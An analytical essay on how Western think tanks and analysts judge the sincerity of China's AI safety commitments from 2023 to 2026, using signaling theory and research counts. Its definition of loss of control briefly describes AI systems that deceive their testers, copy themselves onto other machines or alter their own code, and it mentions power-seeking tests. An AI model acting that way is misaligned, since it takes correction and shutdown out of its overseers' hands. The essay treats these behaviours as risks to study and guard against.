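# Western assessments of whether China's AI safety commitments are sincere, 2023 to 2026

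## The commitments and the people who judge them

Since 2023, China's leaders, scientists and AI companies have made public commitments on AI safety. They have signed international declarations, written safety language into Communist Party documents, founded an association for safety research and set up a new international body. Analysts in the United States and Europe disagree about whether these commitments are sincere. The disagreement matters because Americans often defend their own choices about AI with assumptions about China's. In the introduction to *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host recalls a conference in Berkeley where people, including technical staff of leading AI developers, assumed that China would never slow down, or even that it does not care about AI safety. He says such assumptions help justify fast development schedules, military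 partnerships and export controls on chips.

Two verdicts illustrate the range. In August 2024, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. He wrote that for most of the previous five years outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western worries about catastrophic risk, but that there was now "mounting evidence" that they did. Alex Colville, then a researcher at the China Media Project, looked at much of the same record in late 2025 and advised readers to "expect China first, not safety first".

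Sheehan and Colville contradict each other less directly than their phrases suggest. Sheehan was asking whether a concern about safety exists, while Colville was asking which priority wins when safety and national strategy conflict. Sheehan also thought that China's leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind the United States, and Colville acknowledged that some Chinese scientists seem genuinely motivated. They disagree about how much one can conclude from the public record.

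### Frontier AI risk, loss of control and *anquan*

Frontier AI risk means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as help with building weapons or loss of human control. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), an annual survey that many Western analysts use, took its scope from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. It therefore covers large general models and narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as bioengineering, but not autonomous weapons. Biased sentencing software, which Sheehan cites as an example of present-day harm, is not a frontier AI risk.

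Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This might happen if the system deceives its testers, copies itself onto other machines or alters its own code. Chinese officials are familiar with the idea. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee told developers to watch for all three behaviors, as Ng explained to a Western audience in *AI Policy in China*.

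In Chinese AI policy, however, "controllability" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on a speech Xi Jinping gave in July 2026. Xi also used the word *shikong* (失控), which does translate as "loss of control". Arcesati knew of no earlier case of him applying it specifically to AI, but she thought it unclear whether he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) is blunter, stating that human control in China effectively means control by Party bodies. That may well be right about who would control AI, but it doesn't settle whether the leadership fears that AI could escape human control altogether.

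The word *anquan* (安全) is the hardest to interpret because it means both "safety" and "security". Suppose a rule requires a company to pass an *anquan* assessment before it releases a model. If *anquan* means "safety", the company must find out whether its model could help somebody make a nerve agent, or could escape human control. If it means "security", the company must make sure that hackers cannot steal the model or tamper with it, and a Chinese regulator may also want to check that the model does not produce politically forbidden content.

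The political sense of *anquan* is common in Chinese regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's internet regulator, issued China's first two sets of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The rules required *anquan* evaluations, and Sheehan describes their purpose as stopping the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. Official English versions do not make clear which sense is meant. On 17 July 2026 Xinhua, the state news agency, published two reports from one conference in Shanghai. In *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), Xi wants AI to be "secure and controllable". In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the founding agreement of the new body aims at AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *Anquan*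 is almost certainly the Chinese word behind both "secure" and "safe".

Zhou, Ng and Tse use the English word "safety" for protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accident or misuse, and "security" for protection of AI systems against attack. Some subjects belong under both, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks. Where the context does not show which is meant, they write "safety/security", as does Sheehan. This preserves the ambiguity, so a sceptic and an optimist can each read the same sentence as support for their view. Sheehan holds that official uses of *anquan* have begun to include catastrophic risk. Colville disputed this in an earlier essay for the China Media Project, in July 2025, and argued that the regulator's own technical standards put the political security of the regime first.

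### The commitments

Most of the argument is about eight events:

- October 2023: Xi presents the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk at the British summit.
- July 2024: The Third Plenum, a meeting of top Party leaders, calls for oversight of AI safety.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies sign a pledge on AI safety.
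- February 2025: The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launches.
- July 2025: China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- May 2026: Xi and US President Donald Trump agree on a government dialogue about AI.
- July 2026: Xi attends the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time.

These are very different kinds of commitment. The Bletchley Declaration put no new requirements on the 29 parties that signed it, as Sheehan noted at the time. CnAISDA is an organisation that its founders present as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. WAICO was little more than an announcement at first, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference called its details and timelines vague. A year later it had a headquarters in Shanghai and, by Xinhua's count, 29 founding members, including Russia,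 Pakistan and Indonesia.

The dialogue with Washington is the hardest to classify because it commits both governments to talks but not to any result. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced it on 19 May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, write that it promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, which the two governments had last held in May 2024. In July, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described it in the DigiChina forum as still taking shape.

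### The assessors

An assessor's job, funding and access affect what they are likely to notice. Among think tanks, Carnegie has worked most closely on this question. An endowment from the industrialist Andrew Carnegie and outside grants fund it. It takes no institutional positions, so Sheehan's verdict is his own. Its China AI Initiative combines Chinese-language sources and data with fieldwork, so its researchers meet many of the people they write about. That access led to the first comprehensive analysis of CnAISDA, which Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) when little was publicly known about the organization.

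Access also means that some Western analysts work with the people they assess. Colville observed that two scientists who helped with the CAC's standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Singer contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as did Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of the Beijing survey that Western analysts cite. Carnegie's readings may still be right, and a researcher who never met a Chinese scientist would know less. But agreement between Carnegie and its Chinese contacts should not be treated as agreement between two independent sources.

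Two other Washington organisations see China mainly as a rival. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) works on defence and national security policy, with money from foundations, companies and governments. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) aims to keep the United States ahead in technology. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded it in 2021, and his philanthropy backed it. Both organisations write mainly for American policymakers, and they are interested in Chinese safety commitments chiefly for how they affect the competition between the two countries.

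An institution's type does not determine its verdict. Before a summit in May 2026, McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, expected that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended narrow talks under maximum pressure from export controls (*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). After the summit, Sheehan thought productive talks were possible and leaned towards an exchange of methods for testing models (*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A halt needs China's agreement, so MIRI has a reason to look for signs that China might give it.

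Some assessors rely on short visits. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) draws on conversations in and around the Shanghai conference. The visitors got the impression that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still care mostly about content. Several of their contacts also objected to American limits on computing power, arguing that these leave laboratories with less of it for safety testing. Such statements are better evidence of what Chinese companies want Americans to hear than of how those companies use their computing power.

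The main specialist institute in Europe is MERICS, in Berlin, which a private German foundation, Stiftung Mercator, set up in 2013. Beijing sanctioned it in 2021 in a dispute with the European Union over Xinjiang, which must have made contact with officials harder. Arcesati's comments on Xi's speech rely largely on close reading of which term is new, where it appears in the text and what a Party journal printed the day before. Chatham House, in London, is a general foreign policy institute and treats AI safety as one part of China's bid to shape global rules. The DigiChina forum, which Stanford University hosts, also included commercial analysts. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, used the speech to forecast more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Clients who do business in China need such forecasts whatever Xi privately believes. Lu left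 open whether the new tone was strategic or opportunistic.

The China Media Project comes to the subject from the study of propaganda and censorship. It began in 2004 as a programme at the University of Hong Kong and now works from the United States and Taipei, according to China Media Project's *About Us*. ChinaFile's *China Media Project* describes its aim as promoting journalism and free expression in the Chinese-language world. Its researchers have no privileged access to Chinese officials and hardly need any, because they read Party texts and question the chatbots themselves. For *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found official "information guidance" in all of them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence operations for the Swedish government, paid for the report, though the authors are responsible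 for its conclusions. Colville lived in Beijing from 2019 to 2022 and, according to ASPI's *Alex Colville*, has since joined the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which is partly funded by Australia's defence department. People with this training will quickly spot political control in a safety rule. They have less reason to look for technical work on loss of control, and testing chatbot answers would not reveal it.

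Concordia AI, where Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote their survey, is a social enterprise in Beijing with a second office in Singapore. It is therefore a source for Western assessments rather than a Western assessor, even though it publishes in English and Western analysts get much of what they know about Chinese safety research from its reports. Concordia AI says it briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first edition of the survey, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind.

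Concordia has far better access than any foreigner. Its founder, Brian Tse, told The Cognitive Revolution that it takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies and helps AI companies write safety frameworks. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile from a British research centre, adds that he advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI industry alliance. Concordia says no government funds it. It has disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and states that none of that work related to the 2024 survey.

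Colville names Concordia among the well-connected groups that amplify China's promises. The charge has some force, since an organisation that advises Chinese officials would find it hard to write that they are insincere. Yet Concordia does publish unflattering findings. The 2024 survey reported that industry associations worked primarily on content and data security rather than frontier risk. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, published results from Concordia's own tests of models under the headline that safety against loss of control was stagnating. Western analysts have good reason to use Concordia's facts about papers, standards and test scores, which can be checked. Its judgements of what the leadership intends deserve more caution. Ng was well informed when calling the Third Plenum text one of the strongest public signals of concern at the top, but also had a stake in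 how the leadership's intentions are judged.

Finally, security bodies are the government agencies, commissions and legislative committees that assess China as a matter of national security. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report every year on how economic ties with China affect American security. The House of Representatives added a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2023. Inside the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Chinese models directly. Taxpayers fund all three. Legislators can hold hearings and demand documents, and intelligence agencies have secret sources whose quality no outsider can check. These bodies mostly lack the routine contact with Chinese researchers that Carnegie has. Their mandate is to find threats, and trusting a false promise could hurt them far more than doubting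 a sincere one.

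## What a judgement of sincerity claims and how it can be tested

An analyst who calls a Chinese commitment on AI safety sincere may be making any of four claims. The first is that Chinese actors think the risk is real. The second is that the leadership intends to do something about it. The third, which is stronger, is that the leadership would put safety above a competing goal when the two conflict. The fourth is that the Chinese state could carry out what it intends. Analysts often fail to distinguish these claims, and then treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

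Suppose officials in Beijing become convinced that the next generation of AI models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They might still do nothing, perhaps because they expect American companies to build such models first and think a Chinese rule would make no difference. Now suppose they do intend to act, and order every developer to test for this danger before release. A Chinese company then fails the test with a model that would match the best American ones. If the officials approve it anyway, their intention was real but they ranked safety below catching up. Even if they wanted to block it, a rival ministry might overrule them. This is plausible, since Sheehan noted in 2024 that several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance.

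A government that tries and fails has not been insincere, so capacity is a separate question. It is harder to separate sincerity from how much priority a government gives safety. A sincere commitment reflects a concern that its maker would make some sacrifices to act on, but not necessarily every sacrifice. Colville's warning not to expect "safety first" is therefore compatible with a sincere commitment. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security published an essay on six risks from AI while Beijing rejected American calls to slow development. But Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that Washington did not agree to slow down either when Xi visited that month. Refusing to slow down therefore can't prove that China is insincere unless it proves the same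 of the United States.

### Whose sincerity

A judgement about "China" may refer to its scientists, its companies, a ministry or the top leadership. MIRI's memo of promising signals lists Xi alongside an ambassador to the United Nations and Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yi Zeng has signed an open call to pause giant AI experiments, which is decent evidence of his own views but very little evidence of Xi's.

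Sheehan argues that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, because they tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Their worries are therefore a fair guide to what the leadership hears, though not to what it concludes. The academics' worries are a poor guide to companies, since much of the technical safety research Sheehan surveyed in 2024 came from university groups and relatively little from China's leading AI developers.

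The same phrase can mean something different when it comes from the leadership rather than a ministry. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan treated this as soft law from one ministry, which didn't necessarily represent the leadership's views. Two years later Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words, and Sheehan read them as a principle the top leadership had endorsed.

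### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations have long studied how one state can judge whether another means what it says. Cheap talk is a statement that is about as easy to make whether or not it is true. For example, a government can say at a conference that it fears losing control of AI even if it has no such fear. A costly signal is an act that a party would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said.

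The political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. Leaders who tie their hands lose nothing if they keep the commitment, whereas sunk costs fall on honest and dishonest leaders alike. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledged that this does not seem to hold in every real case.

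Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds. Instalment costs are paid in the future whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the signaller can recoup them by following through. Quek found in experiments that, for every kind except reducible costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose only when the cost was high. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to believe it.

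CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in 2023. Its examples of tying hands include public policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies. It counts licensing rules and testing facilities as sunk costs, and long-running verification of AI systems as an instalment cost. The Bletchley Declaration was in practice close to cheap talk, although it looks like a case of tying hands under this scheme. A public promise ties a leader's hands only if somebody would punish the leader for breaking it. China's leaders face no competitive elections, and the declaration was too general for anyone to catch them breaking it.

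Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that it is harder for a state to convince a rival of its good intentions than of its willingness to fight. Voters may punish a leader who retreats from a threat, but they are less likely to punish one who drops a promise to cooperate with an adversary, so even elected leaders have trouble making such promises credible. A rising power also has reason to look cooperative while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. The most convincing gestures often leave an honest state vulnerable. A Chinese government that sincerely feared AI might still refuse to hold back its best models, because holding them back would weaken it against the United States. The absence of such gestures is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than sceptics tend to assume.

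This theory doesn't fit AI safety perfectly. Yoder asks whether two states' goals are compatible, but a Chinese government hostile to the United States could still fear an AI disaster in Shanghai. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, relies on that self-interest. He expects each country to reduce the risks because it thinks its own security requires this, and calls trust between them "both unrealistic and unnecessary".

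An honest signal can also become outdated. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles: leaders may change or change their minds, and a promise that suits a country today may not suit it once AI has made it far more powerful. Both also apply to China. A commitment China made in 2023, when its companies were behind, is weak evidence of what it would do with a clear lead.

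### What the Bletchley signature was worth

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% belief that the Chinese leadership's concern about frontier AI risk is real. She thinks China would be 90% likely to sign the Bletchley Declaration if the concern were real and 80% likely if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the concern would be real in 300, and China would sign in 270 of those. The concern would not be real in the other 700, and China would sign in 560 of those. China would therefore sign 830 times, and the concern would be real in 270 of those cases, or about 33%. So after China signs, her belief should rise from 30% to about 33%.

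Suppose the government makes a larger sacrifice and holds back a leading Chinese model for six months because it failed a test for loss of control. She thinks this is 50% likely if the concern is real and 10% likely if it is not. The same arithmetic gives 150 cases where the concern is real and 70 where it is not, so her belief rises to about 68%.

| What China does (invented numbers) | Likelihood if concern is real | Likelihood if it is not | Belief afterwards, from 30% |
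|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the declaration | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Refuses to sign | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Holds back the model | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Does not hold it back | 50% | 90% | 19% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 1.125 for the signature and 5 for holding back the model. An act can be strong evidence of sincerity even if a sincere government is unlikely to do it, as long as an insincere one is much less likely to. The table also shows that she would have learned more from a refusal to sign than she did from the signature.

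Sheehan's reading of Bletchley supports a high probability that China would have signed even if it were unconcerned about AI risk. He wrote that China "had plenty of other reasons to attend". Its officials had repeatedly worried about being cut out of international governance, and signing kept them included whether or not they shared the fears in the text. He called the decision significant but not definitive, and left open whether it came from "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". An optimist could argue for a lower probability. At 40%, the signature would raise a 30% belief that China was concerned to 49%. The disagreement over Bletchley is mostly about this probability, and Sheehan's reasons make 80% more plausible than 40%.

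Many weak signals add up to less when they share an explanation. Ten statements, each as informative as the signature, would raise the belief that China is sincere from 30% to 58% if they were independent. They rarely are, because a wish to be included in international talks that explains one diplomatic statement will usually explain the next nine. This is the main weakness of MIRI's list, which includes Bletchley and consists almost entirely of statements.

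### Four practical tests

Nobody can observe these likelihoods directly, so analysts use rougher tests. A common one is whether the speaker was addressing a domestic audience in Chinese. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues for this test on the grounds that most of its sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. A campaign to fool foreigners probably wouldn't take that form. Most of the statements in MIRI's list would fail the test, since they were made at Davos, at the UN Security Council or on a panel with an American senator. But failing it is only weak evidence of insincerity, because diplomats address foreigners as part of their job.

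Passing the test also proves less than one might hope. The same essay warns that savvy speakers avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that prominent people sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote. Some scientists may simply want to be seen among the world's farsighted technologists, most likely, according to the essay, when their interest is recent and shallow. It can also be unclear whom a domestic text speaks for. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but others may read it as the journal's own view.

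The second test is whether the commitment is costly. Its weakness is that a government may accept the cost for reasons other than safety. China requires AI models to be registered and tested, as Sheehan notes, and this would count as a sunk cost in CSET's scheme. But a government that cared only about political content would have imposed the same expense. Yoder describes this as a general problem with reassurance, because observers can see an act without knowing which issue motivated it.

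Analysts also check whether China backs its statements with institutions and money. In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China would create or strengthen bodies that work on frontier AI safety. This test is useful for comparing people who make similar statements. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have both called for more work on safety. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* observes that Zhou's laboratory supports one of China's largest groups of safety researchers, while Huang's academy has not been a major producer of such research. The test is less reliable for the state as a whole, because disputes between ministries can delay new bodies, and an umbrella organisation may have no money even when its members are well funded. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*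 found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, which could mean either indifference or a coalition that leaves resources with its members.

The most demanding test is whether behaviour changes. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them. It added that compliance was patchy worldwide, so an analyst who counts unfulfilled commitments against Chinese companies should count them against others too. This test can also take a long time, because a promise to stop a dangerous model can't be kept or broken until somebody builds one. When a company does break a promise, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company never meant to keep it or lacked the means to.

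Secrecy weakens all these tests except the first, because outsiders cannot tell hidden action from inaction. A Chinese agency that was testing models for help with biological weapons, for example, would have good reason not to publish the results. CSET notes a similar tension between transparency and security for any government that wants to send signals about AI. In the invented example, the analyst's belief fell from 30% to 19% when China did not hold back the model. If outsiders would learn of such a decision only one time in five, hearing nothing should lower her belief only to 28%.

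Sheehan fears that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume the worst, so he recommends dialogue between governments. He writes that Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but that detailed talks often show whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and put effort into safeguards. Such talks are a better test of understanding than of intention, since Sheehan himself says that they do not guarantee action. Only the participants can judge the talks directly, and other analysts have to rely on their account.

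## Scientists' statements and dialogues

Chinese scientists gave Western analysts their first reason to think that anyone influential in China shared the worry about catastrophic AI risk. The scientists' papers and many of their speeches are public, so outsiders can examine them more easily than closed talks between governments. Analysts disagree mostly about how much the scientists' beliefs indicate what China's leadership will do.

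### What the scientists said

In 2021 Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Gao and his co-authors described a system that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human abilities. They argued that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan concedes that the argument was not new but finds the paper notable because of who Gao is. Gao sits on several government advisory bodies and, as of 2024, was the only scientist to have led the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, in a study session on AI.

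The paper is less impressive than that quotation suggests. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the text in its discussion of Huang Tiejun, who also co-wrote it. In one passage "consciousness" seems to mean a mental structure that lets people learn from few examples, and in another a quality that makes a machine evade control. The paper also recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later calls this extremely difficult without emulating a whole human brain. This looks more like familiarity with a Western argument than a worked-out position, though people can sincerely fear something they have not thought through. In July 2024 Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, which doesn't contradict the paper but makes the danger less urgent for policymakers.

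Andrew Yao is a stronger case. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. Sheehan says Yao began speaking publicly about AI safety around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. That October, Yao co-wrote a paper on managing extreme AI risks with fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked progress could end in human extinction, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Their co-authors included Lan Xue, the policy scholar who chairs the ministry committee behind the 2021 ethical norms.

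The same month, Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. Yao convened the dialogues with Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants drew up a list of red lines that AI development should not cross. The signatories included Peng Zhang, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the statements from both meetings dealt with misinformation, terrorists' use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and a loss of control that could risk human extinction.

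These events provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the same people keep appearing. Yao co-wrote the paper, signed both statements and advised on the international scientific report that Bengio led in 2024. Treating these as four separate signs of what "Chinese scientists" think would count Yao four times. Zhang Ya-Qin advised on the same report, and Xue appeared again in April 2026, on a Capitol Hill panel.

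### Counting papers and meetings

Concordia AI's counts cover many more people. For its spring 2024 report, it collected papers and preprints released since April 2023 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only research on frontier models, mainly large models and AI for scientific research, which excluded many safety papers about smaller models. It then sorted the papers by subject, such as alignment (making a system's tendencies beneficial), robustness (resistance to attack and disturbance) and tests for dangerous abilities.

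| Period | Frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from spring 2023 | 6 on average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | around 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures are also Concordia's, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). They cover single months, so the comparison with the earlier averages is rough, and it assumes that Concordia kept the same selection rules. Even so, output seems to have nearly quadrupled in two years.

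The counts do not show whether safety takes up a larger share of Chinese AI research, since research on other AI subjects may have grown as fast. The safety category is also broad. Researchers at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking, which bears directly on loss of control. But the 2024 count also includes watermarks for AI-written text and deepfake detection, which would also be useful to censors, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark for Chinese values such as harmony. The label "Chinese" is loose too, since Concordia's 11 key research groups included Microsoft's Asian laboratory, and ByteDance researchers in the United States did some of the work that counted for their company.

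Most of the groups are in universities, and it is hard to find out who funds them. EconoTimes notes that broad donation figures do not show how much reaches independent researchers. Some early state funding is on record. In 2024 China's national science foundation invited applications for its first projects on value alignment. One call that Concordia listed offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000), a real but very small cost to the state, and only two of its six research directions concerned safety.

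Concordia also counted Track 1.5 dialogues, which include both private experts and officials, and Track 2 dialogues, which include only private experts. Between 2022 and spring 2024, it found eight between China and Western countries that focused on AI, two of them mainly on frontier safety. China and the United States alone held at least 40 Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on all subjects. Most participants in the AI dialogues were experts in foreign policy or military affairs, so the computer scientists in IDAIS were unusual.

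Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held meetings in Shanghai and Beijing on loss of control over AI. Kelly, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describes these meetings as quiet preparatory work. Talks on AI and national security began earlier, and Hass and Edelman (2026), in *The Beijing Brief*, refer to seven years of experience with them at Brookings. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, values unofficial talks but does not think they can replace contact between governments (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*).

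Attendance at dialogues is weak evidence of concern about AI safety, because Chinese hosts may want contact with foreigners for other reasons. In *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a visitor cautions that sources at each laboratory were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". A Beijing newspaper suggested that the same tour had proved to foreign experts that China was capable of breakthroughs.

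### Whether the scientists mean it

Sheehan argues that elite Chinese scientists are worried about catastrophic risk, that scientists like these advise the state, and that their worry therefore reaches policy. Uncertainty about each claim lowers confidence in the conclusion. For illustration, suppose an analyst is 90% sure of the first claim, 90% sure of the second if the first is true, and 50% sure of the third if both are true. She should then be only about 40% confident that the scientists' worry has influenced policy.

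*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous user living in China, challenged the first step in April 2023, before Yao's paper with Hinton and Bengio. Lao Mein argued that Chinese scientists know which words Western counterparts expect and write "diversity" and "inclusion" to get papers published, so a statement about AI risk in a paper from Peking University need not mean that Chinese intellectuals take the risk seriously. Lao Mein also saw almost no safety field in China: the online forums consisted mostly of expatriates and people living abroad, one group did technical alignment work at its founder's own expense, and the only significant organisation was Concordia, known in Chinese as Anyuan.

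One commenter fairly complained that the post offered almost no evidence. Lao Mein's prediction that the field would look the same in five years on its current path has also held up poorly. A year later, Concordia listed 11 research groups, although it defined safety research more broadly than technical alignment.

The suspicion about motive is harder to dismiss. The best-known items in the record are papers and declarations written jointly with Westerners, as one would expect if Chinese scientists were telling foreign partners what those partners wanted to hear. Yet Lao Mein's replies to comments suggest indifference more than pretence. The coworkers Lao Mein described mostly did not deny AI risk when they heard about it. They found it interesting, said they would consider a well-paid job working on it, and went back to their tasks.

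Speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences are the best evidence against the charge that China's scientists are performing for foreigners, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects many from three scientists. In 2015, Huang wrote about machines that might surpass the human brain. He was mostly hopeful, but unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". He later signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, and in 2025 said that the right response to AI risk was to speed up defences, because nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp. Zhou Bowen argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, warned in 2022, before ChatGPT, that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only when machines approached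 human intelligence.

The speeches do not show that these three scientists share the concerns raised at IDAIS. In 2022 Zhang Bo dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons and was more concerned about deepfake fraud. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the subject. The scientists in the essay were chosen from among the most vocal on safety, so it does not show how many of their colleagues agree.

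What Chinese audiences read provides a different kind of evidence. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a GovAI fellow examined 61 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years. The essays were Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks and others, the scenario "AI 2027", and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The last two each drew more than 20 Chinese articles and probably over a million readers.

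Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the essay they discussed. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. Among sources discussing Amodei's essay, 18% mentioned it. One financial news provider translated almost all of that essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The study attributes such cuts mainly to individual editors, because the originals were freely accessible in China and some sources openly discussed the passages about China.

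The study shows that AI catastrophe is not a taboo subject in Chinese media and that interest in it goes well beyond expatriates on safety forums, but it is weaker evidence of agreement. The fellow saw "serious, sympathetic engagement", but an outlet can summarise an essay neutrally without sympathising with it, and the sample contained only outlets that had chosen to cover the essays. Lily Kuo reported in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, September 2026) that many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. Both findings can be right if the people who read long essays about superintelligence are a minority, as they surely are in most countries.

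State media played little part in the coverage in the study. One state outlet covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Later that year the *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report. The editors evidently thought the subject safe to print, though reporting Americans' worries does not commit the Party to anything.

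### From advice to policy

The second step, that worried scientists advise the state, is the best documented. In 2026, for example, Zhou Bowen became chair of a new standards group on AI safety. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs come from a police research institute and state cybersecurity bodies, and may have other priorities.

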